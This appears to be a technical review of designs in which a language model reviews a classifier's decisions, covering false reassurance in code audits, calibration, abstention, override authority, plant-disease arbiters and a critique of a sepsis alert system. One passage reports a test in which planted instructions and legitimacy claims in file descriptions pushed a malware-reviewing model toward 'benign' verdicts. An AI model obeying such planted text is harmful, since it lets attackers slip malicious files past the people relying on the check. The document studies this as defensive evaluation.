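False reassurance reduced deepseek-chat's detection of real flaws from 75% to 64%. It also reduced detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven newer models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations tested. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on safe code from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

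The model could recognise most false reassurances but often didn't check for them. During the audit, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false reassurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim in a separate call, it refuted 79% of false alarms and 76% of false reassurances. True notes raised overall accuracy by only 2 points, which could be chance, so they offered little benefit to weigh against the harm.

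A low classifier score is probably riskier to show than a high one, because it could reassure a sepsis reviewer and discourage it from searching the notes for an infection. But the models' healthy suspicion of false alarms may not carry over to scores, since a bare 0.97, unlike a claim about a line of code, gives the reviewer nothing to check.

Showing a model a probability can also make it more willing to decide. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, let GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. Adding a probability to the prompt made the models more decisive, even when it was the model's own earlier estimate and so added no information. A reviewer that is allowed to answer "cannot tell" could therefore use that option less often after seeing a score.

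Not every language model follows the classifier's label. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026), in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, had GPT-5.4-mini decide which papers belonged in eight reviews of drug research. It disagreed with the classifier's label on 54% of papers when it saw only the label, and on 55% when it also saw the scores. Showing the scores saved more screening work than showing the label alone, so a designer who shows the model any classifier output should probably include the score. The test is weak evidence about expert review, because the prompt gave the drug class and the number of relevant papers but no real inclusion criteria. For one review, the model kept roughly 1,600 of 2,544 papers, including 40 of the 41 relevant ones.

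### Hiding the score without losing it

A reviewer that doesn't see the classifier's score can give an independent verdict, but the combining rule then has to take the score into account. Otherwise, a classifier decision scored 0.95 would count the same as one scored 0.55. The likelihood-ratio test described earlier combines the score and the verdict outside the language model.

Showing the language model the classifier's score and also using that score in the combining rule counts it twice, as can happen with a semantic cue. If the reviewer follows a score of 0.80, its agreement adds no information, but a combining rule that assumes a likelihood ratio of 5.7 would raise the estimated probability from 80% to 96%. The designer must therefore measure the likelihood ratio with the exact prompt the live system will use.

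*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also keeps prior knowledge out of the prompt. A small language model writes imaginary case descriptions for each possible diagnosis. A statistical procedure compares them with the real case, then combines the result with a doctor's prior probabilities. A classifier's probabilities could replace the doctor's. On published case reports, the method's uncertainty separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.760 for the model's own answer probabilities. The most accurate version needs many generated descriptions per case, which makes it a poor choice for urgent decisions.

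If the reviewer needs the tool's findings, it could first judge the case without them and then reconsider with them. Liu and Gao found that this helped models use true notes but gave little protection against false reassurance. Telling the model to treat reassurances as unverified claims initially raised accuracy by 18 points, but the gain shrank to 8 points on new code and could have been chance.

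Checking each claim in a separate call worked better. When deepseek-chat was then given the claims that the code contradicted, its detection rate on new code rose from 54% to 66% when the notes were falsely reassuring, and did not fall when the notes were true. The gain for a second model, qwen-plus, was half as large and could have been due to chance. This method doubles the number of calls and works only for claims the reviewer can check, such as "no antibiotic given", which excludes scores.

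Developers should test the reviewer on the same labelled cases with and without the classifier's score, and show the score only if the final decisions are better with it.

### How sure the reviewer says it is

A combining rule would work better with an estimate of the reviewer's reliability on each case. The reviewer can state its own confidence, but *Answer or Defer?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which stated confidence was often too high and only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. In the kidney study it was almost useless. Qwen's mean confidence was 0.934 on the 35 patients for whom it was right 54% of the time, and it hardly varied elsewhere.

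Dasula and colleagues replaced this number with the output of a calibrator, a small model that predicts whether Qwen is right. Its main idea is to compare the features that Qwen reports as most important with those that XGBoost actually used. The disagreement score is

disagreement = 1 − τ

where τ is the rank correlation between the two lists. The score is 0 when they have the same order and 2 when one reverses the other. The calibrator also receives three other measures of overlap, both models' confidence and the difference between them.

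For Qwen with four examples, the calibrator reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.254 to 0.080. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.533 to 0.710. The calibrator correctly predicted whether Qwen was right for 77% of patients, but always predicting "right" would have been correct for 68%. Since XGBoost's confidence was among the inputs, the results don't show how much the attributions contributed. The calibrator also predicts only whether Qwen is right, while an override helps only if XGBoost is wrong as well.

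Newer models can state their confidence much more accurately on familiar kinds of question. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 was right on 83% with a mean confidence of 0.81, while Mistral-7B was right on 50% with a mean confidence of 0.99. The researchers then replaced each right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

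| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean confidence | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.69 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.86 | 42.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 0.97 | 82.8% |

GPT-5 usually guessed when the right option was removed from a question, but its confidence fell. This test is an imperfect substitute for missing clinical information, since the questions still contained all their facts. In a second test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings that details might be incomplete, and confidence barely changed. That is less worrying than they suggest, because the warnings removed no information and accuracy barely changed either. Still, a designer shouldn't rely on the reviewer to notice missing information. Ordinary code can check whether the necessary notes exist before calling the model.

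### Asking the same model again

Some systems run a second pass when the reviewing model expresses uncertainty. In the screening study, the trigger was GPT-5.4-mini stating low or medium confidence or using a word such as "might" or "unclear". The second prompt added the classifier's scores and asked the model to reconsider. The second pass ran on 22.2% of papers and changed 0.0% of those decisions. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha conclude that such designs don't work with current models.

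Zero changed decisions out of thousands is suspicious, and other figures in the paper don't fit it. Second calls for 22% of papers should have increased token use by about a quarter, but the average was 323 tokens per paper, compared with 324 for a single pass. If no decision changed, the final results should also have closely matched those of the single pass, but in the review of anti-inflammatory drugs, positive predictive value was 14.3%, up from 12.0% in the single pass.

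A software fault could explain the zero. The program saved each reply under the paper, the test condition, the classifier's label and the model's name, and reused it when all four matched. If all four were the same in both passes, the program would have returned the first reply without calling the model again. The experiment needs repeating before anyone treats it as proof that language models can't revise their decisions. A better second pass would also give the model new information about the case, such as the full paper when the first pass had only the abstract.

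## How much authority to give the language model

The combining rule determines what the reviewer's answer can change. Some designs let the language model only comment on the classifier's decision, others let it replace the decision, and several fall in between. Giving the reviewer less authority limits both the errors it can introduce and the errors it can correct.

| Design | Decision rule | Errors it can introduce | Errors it can't introduce | Where it suits |
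|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | The classifier's decision stands | None directly, but a comment can mislead its reader | Automatic overrides | A person already reads every case |
| Extract facts for a fixed rule | A written rule combines the score with facts that the model reports | Those that follow from a misread fact | Decisions the rule doesn't permit | Text contains the deciding facts and experts agree on the rule |
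| Confirm or send to a person | The decision stands if the reviewer agrees; otherwise a person decides | Delays and the person's own mistakes | Overrides that no person approved | Disagreements are few and errors are expensive |
| One direction only | The reviewer may raise alarms but not cancel them, or the reverse | One kind of error | The opposite kind | One kind of error is much worse |
| Choose among candidates | The reviewer picks one of the classifiers' labels | A wrong choice between candidates | Labels that no classifier proposed | Several classifiers often disagree |
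| Replace freely | The reviewer's answer is final | Any | None | Tests show that the reviewer does better on the reviewed cases |

The order is approximate because a fixed rule can give the language model considerable power, as the sepsis rules do by letting one extracted fact cancel an alarm.

Published work gives little help in choosing a design. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) sorts the roles of language models into seven types, including explanation generator, feature extractor, escalation component and classifier. Most of its 18 sources on fraud used the model in a selective or supporting role. None gave clear figures for delay or cost per decision, or any evidence of calibration.

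### Facts for a rule, or a question for a person

Asking a reviewer only for facts can make it harder to manipulate. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports a test of the model CLM-8B on synthetic file descriptions containing planted instructions and claims of legitimacy. The planted text shifted 70.5% of CLM-8B's verdicts on malware towards "benign" when the model was asked directly whether a file was malicious, but shifted only 11% of its answers to narrow questions about the file. Narrow answers can still be wrong, some kinds more often than others. CLM-8B never confirmed a capability that a file lacked, but it confirmed 17% of random names of imported functions. A designer should therefore measure the error rate for each fact that the rule uses.

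Sending disagreements to a person has a cost too. Fanconi and van der Schaar express the trade-off as

risk = P(wrong and not sent to a person) + λ_c × expected computing cost + λ_a × P(sent to a person)

Here λ_a is the penalty for one handover, measured in errors. The formula assumes the person is always right, so a real calculation also has to count the person's mistakes.

In the earlier hospital example, a missed case was ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the 660 contradicted alarms (600 false and 60 real) did 600 units of harm whether the system cancelled them all or kept them all. A doctor who judged 95% of them correctly would leave 30 false alarms and miss 3 real cases, for a total of 60 units. Handing all 660 to the doctor would therefore save 540 units, which is worthwhile if each handover does less than about 0.8 units of harm.

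### Overrides in one direction

Suppose a classifier monitors smoke and heat sensors, and a language model looks at camera images. A missed fire is far worse than a needless evacuation, so the language model is allowed to raise an alarm but not cancel one. With this rule, it can't make the system miss a fire that the sensors would have caught.

The same rule, that the language model can add flags but not remove them, would be dangerous at a health insurer that uses a classifier to flag treatment requests for refusal. The model could deny care to patients whom the classifier had approved. Here the safe rule is usually to let the model remove flags but not add them. But a drug that dissolves blood clots can cause fatal bleeding, so approving it for the wrong patient may be worse than wrongly refusing it. The designer therefore has to compare the harm of the two errors, whichever outcome is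 labelled "positive".

A one-way rule limits only one kind of error. A reviewer that can only raise alarms can't lower sensitivity, but the rule doesn't limit how much it can raise the false positive rate. If it checked the fire cameras every minute and wrongly raised the alarm once in 10,000 checks, it would cause about 53 false evacuations a year, and people would soon stop leaving. A reviewer that can only raise alarms therefore still needs a trigger that keeps it from reviewing most ordinary cases.

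A designer can also limit how far the reviewer can move a verdict. Iqbal and colleagues let their reviewer either confirm a verdict or move it by one tier.

### Choosing among the classifiers' labels

With several classifiers, the reviewer can act as an arbiter that chooses between their labels. If each classifier contributes only its most likely label, the system needn't call the reviewer when they agree. With one classifier, the reviewer can choose from that classifier's two or three most likely labels.

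Constrained decoding guarantees that the model will keep to the list, which an instruction in the prompt doesn't. At each step, the program permits only words that continue an allowed label. *You May Speak Freely* (2025) uses two calls to identify species in photographs. The model first describes the photograph in its own words, then turns that description into a label under constrained decoding, without seeing the photograph again. A strict list forces a choice even when every candidate is wrong, so it should usually include "none of these".

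### Two arbiters for plant disease

In *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis*, Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues (2026) tested arbiters that could also ignore the candidates. They trained two image classifiers, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, to recognise diseased and healthy leaves. The arbiters were Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B, small open models that can run on a laptop or similar device. Each arbiter received the photograph, each classifier's three most likely labels with their confidence, and background such as the crop's value. It then gave a diagnosis, its reasons, a risk level and treatment advice.

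The first test used 252 photographs from PlantDoc, a public collection gathered from the internet, and had 27 possible labels. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Published accuracy | Right, of all 252 | Right where classifiers agreed (147) | Right where they disagreed (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 59.1% | 149 | 115 | 34 (32.4%) |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.9% | 161 | 115 | 46 (43.8%) |
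| Gemma 4 E4B | 68.5% | 163 | 113 | 50 (47.6%) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 67.2% | 164 | 110 | 54 (51.4%) |

The main result Sapkota and colleagues report is that the arbiters did best where the classifiers disagreed. But their headline accuracies exclude images for which the arbiter gave no usable answer, 14 for Gemma and 8 for Qwen. If those count as errors, Gemma's accuracy is 64.7% and Qwen's is 65.1%, and Gemma's lead over ConvNeXt-Tiny shrinks from 4.6 points to 0.8. Excluding unanswered images would be reasonable if they went to a person, but then ConvNeXt-Tiny should also be scored only on the images the arbiter answered.

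Compared with ConvNeXt-Tiny, Gemma corrected 11 errors and introduced 9, while Qwen corrected 12 and introduced 9. These differences could easily be due to chance. Even Qwen's eight-image lead on the disputed photographs is weak evidence, because Qwen corrected only 12 errors there and introduced 4. Each arbiter also answered only once per image, and its answers vary from run to run at the setting used.

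The study didn't test averaging the two classifiers' probabilities, an obvious alternative that takes little compute. Sapkota and colleagues cite earlier plant-disease research in which such combinations gained 3 to 8 points over a single classifier. Picking the correct label whenever either classifier had it would have been right on 195 images, or 77%, so either method had plenty of room to improve.

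### How bad were the free overrides?

When an arbiter rejected both classifiers' top labels, it was rarely right. Gemma did this 22 times and was right 3 times (13.6%), and Qwen did it 17 times and was right 3 times (17.6%). Sapkota and colleagues conclude that language models should choose between the classifiers' answers rather than make their own diagnoses.

The tables suggest that many of these weren't real overrides. Gemma gave a risk level for all 252 images, so its 14 missing answers were probably readable replies whose diagnosis didn't match any of the 27 labels. Such a diagnosis also matches neither classifier, so the researchers' program would have counted it as an override. If so, Gemma made only 8 real overrides, of which 3 were right. By the same reasoning, Qwen made 11 real overrides rather than 17, and 3 of them were right. Readers could check this inference from the published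 totals against the PlantDoc outputs that Sapkota and colleagues have released.

The accuracy of overrides is also hard to interpret without the classifier's accuracy on the same images. The totals imply that ConvNeXt-Tiny was right on 5 to 9 of the 22 images where Gemma rejected both labels. Keeping ConvNeXt-Tiny's label every time would have given 165 to 169 right answers instead of 163. The free overrides probably did some harm, but there were far too few of them to establish a "collapse".

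### The robot's photographs

The second and third tests used images of tomato plants that a robot took in North Carolina in July and August 2025. The only possible labels were early blight, late blight and Septoria leaf spot. These counts include missing answers as errors.

| | July (403 images) | August (715 images) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 right | 397 | 692 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny right | 402 | 703 |
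| Gemma right | 400 | 707 |
| Qwen right | 388 | 649 |
| Images on which the classifiers disagreed | 7 | 29 |
| Of these, right: ConvNeXt-Tiny / Gemma / Qwen | 6 / 4 / 1 | 20 / 24 / 15 |
| Gemma's overrides of both classifiers (right) | 0 | 1 (0) |
| Qwen's overrides of both classifiers (right) | 8 (0) | 54 (1) |

Qwen's August result is much better evidence against free overrides than anything from PlantDoc. Both classifiers were wrong on only 3 of the 715 images, so at most 3 overrides could have been right, but Qwen made 54. ConvNeXt-Tiny was right on at least 51 of those. The same model with the same kind of prompt overrode both classifiers on 2% of images in July and 7.6% in August. An operator who had approved free overrides after the July test would have had no warning of the increase.

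Gemma's August result is more encouraging. The model corrected seven of ConvNeXt-Tiny's errors and introduced three, all on disputed images. That difference could be chance, though Sapkota and colleagues consider 29 disputed images a reasonable sample. The robot also took pictures within about a second of each other, so several of the 29 may show the same leaf.

The classifiers' near-perfect scores are probably too high for the same reason. The researchers divided the images at random, which can put nearly identical frames in both the training and test sets. All the late blight images came from one field and the images of the other two diseases came from another, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise the field. They would probably make more errors on a new farm, leaving an arbiter more to correct.

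Sapkota and colleagues propose limiting the arbiter to the classifiers' most likely labels. The effect depends on how many labels each classifier contributes. The arbiters were given each classifier's top three, which excluded nothing because there were only three diseases. Limiting them to each classifier's top label would have blocked all 54 of Qwen's overrides.

Even comments need testing, as the arbiters' risk levels show. Qwen rated 92 PlantDoc images "critical" and Gemma 25, although their accuracy was almost equal. In August, Qwen rated 35% of the tomato images critical and Gemma 21%, while 20% showed late blight, the only disease that the system's background data marked as urgent. Gemma's total was close to the true share, but it may not have chosen the right images. Contrary to the paper, Qwen didn't always exaggerate, since in July it rated 32% of images critical when 35% showed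 late blight. A farmer who sprayed after every "critical" rating would have treated many more plants on Qwen's advice than on Gemma's, even if a classifier had made every diagnosis.

### When the reviewer may answer "cannot decide"

Any of these designs can include an option to abstain, which hands the case to a person or leaves the classifier's decision in place. Models differ greatly in how often they abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with the option "I abstain from answering". They then replaced the right answer to each question with another wrong one. The table below shows results for five of the models, and its last column contains approximate values calculated from the published figures.

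| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Right when it answered, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 69% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average across the eight models. A model that doesn't know the answer can't tell that it has been removed and should abstain both times, so the small rise doesn't necessarily show a failure to notice that no option is right. The last column is more useful to a designer. Sonnet 5 abstained on nearly half of the questions and was no more accurate on the rest than Gemini, which answered almost everything. Astra abstained even more but was usually right when it answered. No expert checked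 the questions, so some answers marked right may be wrong.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that models use something like an internal level of confidence to decide whether to abstain. Altering that signal inside Gemma 3 27B moved its abstention rate between 7% and 66.5%. But a model's own threshold for abstaining may be poorly suited to the task. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of 1,000 factual questions when it had to answer. When it was given a fifth option to abstain if unsure and warned to be careful, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%.

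Ordinary code could probably have made a better selection. The probabilities that GPT-4o gave its answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.90, so accepting only the 43% of answers with the highest probability should give an accuracy of around 90%. Where the provider exposes these probabilities, a threshold set on labelled cases is likely to work better than inviting the model to abstain. A threshold written into the prompt is less dependable. Under one wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. When the researchers tested 20 paraphrases, only 13 produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%, which should make a model abstain every time.

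Small models may not follow the rule for abstaining even when they understand the case. In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four decision models of about 4 billion parameters on sorting texts into categories, some with their own option and the rest belonging under "Other". One model, Intern-Decision, could identify the category of 329 test questions. It chose the right option for 97.9% of them when the category had its own option, but for only 23.1% when the right choice was "Other", defined as anything the remaining options didn't cover. Another model, Kev, made far fewer of these errors.

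Moving the rule from the model into code raised the share of questions handled correctly in both situations from 21.0% to 65.8%. Intern-Decision only named the category, and code decided whether it belonged under "Other". Similarly, a reviewer could report that the notes contain no examination since admission, and a fixed rule could then send the case to a person.

### For and against free overrides

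The best argument for letting the reviewer replace decisions freely is that nothing else can correct some errors. Both classifiers were wrong on 57 of the PlantDoc images, so choosing between their top labels could not have corrected those errors. A classifier also can't name a disease that was absent from its training data, whereas a language model may have been trained on text about it. The arbiters in this study were very small, and a leading model of late 2026 would probably have diagnosed the images better. In the emotion system that Udayagiri and colleagues tested, free replacement improved on the classifier.

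However, Gemma and Qwen each corrected only 3 of the 57 shared errors. A stronger model would still need strong evidence to override classifiers that are already accurate. In the August images, the odds that an agreed label was right were 683 to 3, or about 228 to 1. Even if overriding a correct label and keeping a wrong one are equally bad, the model's contradiction would need a likelihood ratio above 228 to justify changing the label. On PlantDoc the odds were only 115 to 32, or about 3.6 to 1, which a moderately good reviewer could overcome.

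With 27 labels, however, a reviewer must name the right disease as well as detect that the classifiers are wrong. Gemma rejected the classifiers' shared label on nine PlantDoc images. That label was wrong on six of the nine, compared with 22% of all images on which the classifiers agreed, so the rejections were a useful warning. But Gemma's diagnosis was right on only one. Replacing the classifiers' labels with Gemma's would have corrected one error and introduced three, whereas sending the nine images to a plant pathologist could have corrected six.

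## A worked case: reducing false sepsis alarms

COMPOSER-LLM is the San Diego sepsis system in which Mixtral 8x7B reviews uncertain scores from COMPOSER, a neural network that the two emergency departments were already using. In May 2025, Shashikumar and colleagues reported that the review more than doubled the alarms' positive predictive value while barely changing sensitivity. The notes do seem to help, but the improvement is probably much smaller than reported, mainly because of how the researchers counted false alarms.

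### From score to alarm

Starting two hours after a patient arrives, COMPOSER estimates every hour the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. For a score between 0.5 and 0.75, the system takes these steps:

1. It cuts all the notes written since admission into overlapping pieces. For each of 51 signs, it retrieves the five pieces whose embeddings are most similar to the sign's.
2. Mixtral reads those pieces and answers whether the sign is present, with a short reason. It answers three times for each sign and the majority counts, so one review can take 153 answers.
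3. A formula ranks the 19 conditions, and the alarm sounds if severe sepsis is in the top five and Mixtral has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The majority vote over three runs probably adds little, since repeated answers from one model tend to share their errors. For a sample patient in *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* (2025), the runs agreed on all nine signs of sepsis.

The ranking uses Bayes' rule:

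P(D | signs) = P(D) × P(sign₁ | D) × P(sign₂ | D) × … ÷ P(signs)

P(D) is the probability of condition D before anyone reads the notes, and P(sign₁ | D) is the chance that a patient with D has the first sign. P(signs) is the same for every condition, so it doesn't affect their order.

Suppose a patient scores 0.64, and Mixtral finds a fever, aching muscles with a headache and, by two votes to one, a suspected bacterial infection. These values for the five leading conditions are invented.

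| Condition | Before the notes | Fever | Aches | Suspected infection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.01008 |
| Severe sepsis | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.00480 |
| Covid-19 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00350 |
| Heart failure | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00005 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |

The alarm sounds because sepsis ranks second and Mixtral has found a suspected infection, even though influenza is about twice as likely as sepsis. A "no" on the infection question would have kept the alarm off. The answer to that question affects the outcome twice, because it is both a factor in the product of likelihoods and a separate requirement for the alarm. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that signs occur independently within each condition, but fever and raised inflammatory markers often appear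 together.

The real likelihoods are closer to tuned weights than to medical facts, because the researchers adjusted them to work well on patients from September 2023. Shashikumar and Nemati's *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis* lists the values for a simpler version of the system. Fever has a likelihood of 0.9 in sepsis, but low blood pressure, a classic sign of severe sepsis, has only 0.05. Another hospital would probably have to retune the likelihoods.

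### The results

The main test used emergency visits from October to December 2023. Shashikumar and Nemati report 1,320 visits for the same months, about 215 of them with sepsis. The counts below are calculated from those totals and the published percentages.

| Version | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis patients flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone, threshold 0.6 | 72.9% | 22.6% | 157 | 537 |
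| Mixtral asked directly about sepsis | 34.4% | 35.1% | 74 | 137 |
| Signs extracted, likelihood of sepsis only | 72.1% | 31.9% | 155 | 331 |
| Signs extracted, 19 conditions ranked | 72.1% | 52.9% | 155 | 138 |

All three versions with Mixtral raise an alarm for every score above 0.75 and differ only in how they handle scores in the band. The last version, which is the full system, also ran in silent mode from May to mid-June 2024 on 754 visits, where notes were sometimes incomplete. Its positive predictive value was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and sensitivity was 70.8% for both. In each period, the review appeared to remove about three-quarters of the false alarms.

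The two systems had equal sensitivity but flagged different patients, so a hospital that switches gives up some real alarms in exchange for others. In the supplement, when Mixtral reviewed only scores between 0.5 and 0.6, sensitivity rose to 82.5% because it found about 21 patients with sepsis whom COMPOSER alone would have missed. Extending the band to 0.75 lowered sensitivity to 72.1%, because Mixtral's answers cancelled alarms for about 22 patients with sepsis whom COMPOSER alone would have flagged.

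### Extracting signs or judging the case

When Mixtral diagnosed sepsis itself, the system flagged fewer than half as many sepsis patients as when Mixtral only extracted signs. Shashikumar and colleagues see this as support for using language models to retrieve information rather than to diagnose. A doctor can also check an extracted sign such as "temperature 102.7" against the notes more easily than a verdict of sepsis, and a designer can adjust the formula without changing the model.

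But the comparison was not quite fair to direct judgement. The prompt asked whether sepsis was present, defined as an infection with evidence of organ dysfunction. The system was meant to warn before sepsis began, so a correct "no" could later count as a missed case. The researchers had also tuned the likelihoods on earlier patients, whereas a yes-or-no question has no threshold to tune. The version that calculated only the likelihood of sepsis flagged 81 more patients with sepsis than the direct question did, and raised 194 more false alarms. Part of the difference may therefore come from a looser criterion rather than better reading.

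The result also covers only one old model, Mixtral. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* had newer models judge emergency charts directly for missed diagnoses, and sensitivity in one group of patients ranged from 5.6% for GPT-5 mini to 55.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The task was different, but these results suggest that Mixtral's poor result is weak evidence about direct judgement by other models.

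Extraction also produces errors. *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text* (McMurry, Phelan and colleagues, 2025) tested Mixtral on 11 respiratory symptoms in notes from a children's emergency department. Its F1 was 0.835, compared with 0.914 for GPT-4. For one patient in the San Diego data, Mixtral's output listed blood pressure and pulse as normal, then gave low blood pressure and a fast pulse as evidence of organ dysfunction. Two of the developers checked 50 charts and saw no significant hallucinations, but they don't give an error rate for each sign.

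This work may not need a larger model. Shashikumar and Nemati replaced Mixtral with Llama-3 8B in the likelihood-only version and got almost the same results, with a sensitivity of 70.3% and a positive predictive value of 32.5%. The server for Llama cost $1.21 an hour instead of $5.67. Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues found that language models extracted signs and symptoms from admission notes about as accurately as doctors reviewing the records (*Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, 2025).

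### A lopsided count

The invented patient above had influenza. If that patient never develops sepsis, the alarm is false, but Shashikumar and colleagues would not have counted it as a false positive. They counted an alarm for a patient with sepsis as a true positive if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but counted an alarm for a patient without sepsis as a false positive only if sepsis ranked first. The live system can't apply this distinction because it depends on who later develops sepsis, so it raises the alarm whenever sepsis ranks in the top five and Mixtral has found a suspected infection.

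The researchers don't say how many false alarms the rule left out, but their other results suggest there were many. When Mixtral reviewed only scores between 0.5 and 0.6, the system kept every alarm above 0.6 and could only add to them. It added about 21 true alarms, but the published percentages allow for at most two more false ones. Up to 568 patients without sepsis had scores that peaked in that range. It is much more likely that Mixtral caused false alarms that the rule left out than that it sorted so many emergency patients almost without error.

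The likelihood-only version is a cleaner test because it doesn't rank conditions and so isn't affected by the rule. It raises an alarm in the band if Mixtral finds a suspected infection and the calculated likelihood of sepsis passes a cut-off. At most 137 of its 331 false alarms came from scores above 0.75, since the direct-question version raised those same alarms and had only 137 false ones. Mixtral must therefore have found a suspected infection and enough other signs of sepsis in at least 194 patients without sepsis. If sepsis also ranked in the top five for all of them, the full system's positive predictive value would be about 32% instead of 52.9%.

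A safer estimate of the benefit is therefore the gain from the likelihood-only version, from 22.6% to 31.9% in the first period and from 25.1% to 36.3% in the silent test. In the first period, this version produced about 38% fewer false alarms at nearly the same sensitivity. Ranking the other conditions may improve on this, but the amount can't be determined from the published figures. They also don't include a version limited to bacterial infection, so the formula may add less than its complexity suggests.

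### The threshold and the missing patients

The researchers compared the full system with COMPOSER at its old threshold of 0.6. A hospital could also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold to 0.75 without using a language model, but they don't report how that would have worked. The direct-question version raised every alarm above 0.75 and still flagged only 34.4% of patients with sepsis, so the 0.75 threshold alone could not have flagged more than that. The two extraction versions flagged at least 81 more patients with sepsis. This is good evidence that the notes helped, and it doesn't depend on how false alarms were counted. The comparison at 0.6 is also reasonable for the likelihood-only version, because its sensitivity was almost the same as COMPOSER's at that threshold.

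A bigger problem is that the study included only visits with at least one score above 0.5. Leaving out the others doesn't change the positive predictive value, since those patients could never have set off an alarm. But it removes every patient with sepsis whom COMPOSER scored too low for review. If there were 50 such patients in the first period, the full system's sensitivity would be 155 out of 265, or 58%, instead of 72.1%.

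The selection also makes the reported alarm rates hard to apply to a normal department. Sepsis occurred in 16% to 18% of the study's visits. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports sepsis in 2.9% of 198,494 hospital encounters under a similar definition. Shashikumar and colleagues' figures correspond to a drop from about 18 false alarms a day to 4 in a 20-bed unit, but only if every bed held a patient like those in the study.

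There was often little time for an early warning. Half of the sepsis patients in the silent test met the definition within 2.3 hours of arrival, and predictions began two hours after arrival. A quarter met it within 1.2 hours, which is puzzling because the researchers say they excluded anyone who had sepsis before predictions began. They don't report how long before sepsis the alarms sounded.

### Notes that repeat the doctor's suspicion

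Doctors usually write down a suspected infection, so Mixtral may find the suspicion in the notes and the system may alert staff to something they already know. For the supplement's sample patient, Mixtral's reason for answering yes was a "suspected UTI" (urinary tract infection), which probably came from the notes.

The definition of sepsis used to score the alarms also depends on this suspicion. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and the patient had signs of organ dysfunction. A doctor's suspicion can therefore set off an alarm and later help that alarm count as correct.

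Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, describe the opposite danger, which they call an awareness deadlock. A doctor who doesn't suspect sepsis orders no tests, a model scores the patient as lower risk because the tests are missing, and the low score makes the doctor even less likely to order them. COMPOSER-LLM could produce a similar deadlock. If the notes don't mention an infection, Mixtral may find no suspicion of one, and the formula will cancel an alarm that COMPOSER alone would have raised. Nobody has reported how many of the 22 real alarms it cancelled fit this pattern.

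*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a sepsis model can depend on what clinicians already know. The study tested the first version of the widely used Epic sepsis model, which uses structured records rather than notes, on 77,582 hospital stays.

| Predictions included | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
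| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before the first blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before any sign that clinicians were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 |

Before clinicians acted, the model did no better than guessing. COMPOSER-LLM makes no predictions after a patient has received antibiotics, which removes the most obvious source of this problem. But it can still make them after a doctor has ordered a blood culture, or antibiotics that the patient hasn't yet received. Its positive predictive value was highest, at about 80% in each period, for patients whose doctors had already ordered both, the group for whom staff needed the alarm least. Shashikumar and colleagues don't report how well it worked before doctors showed any suspicion, which would be more useful to know.

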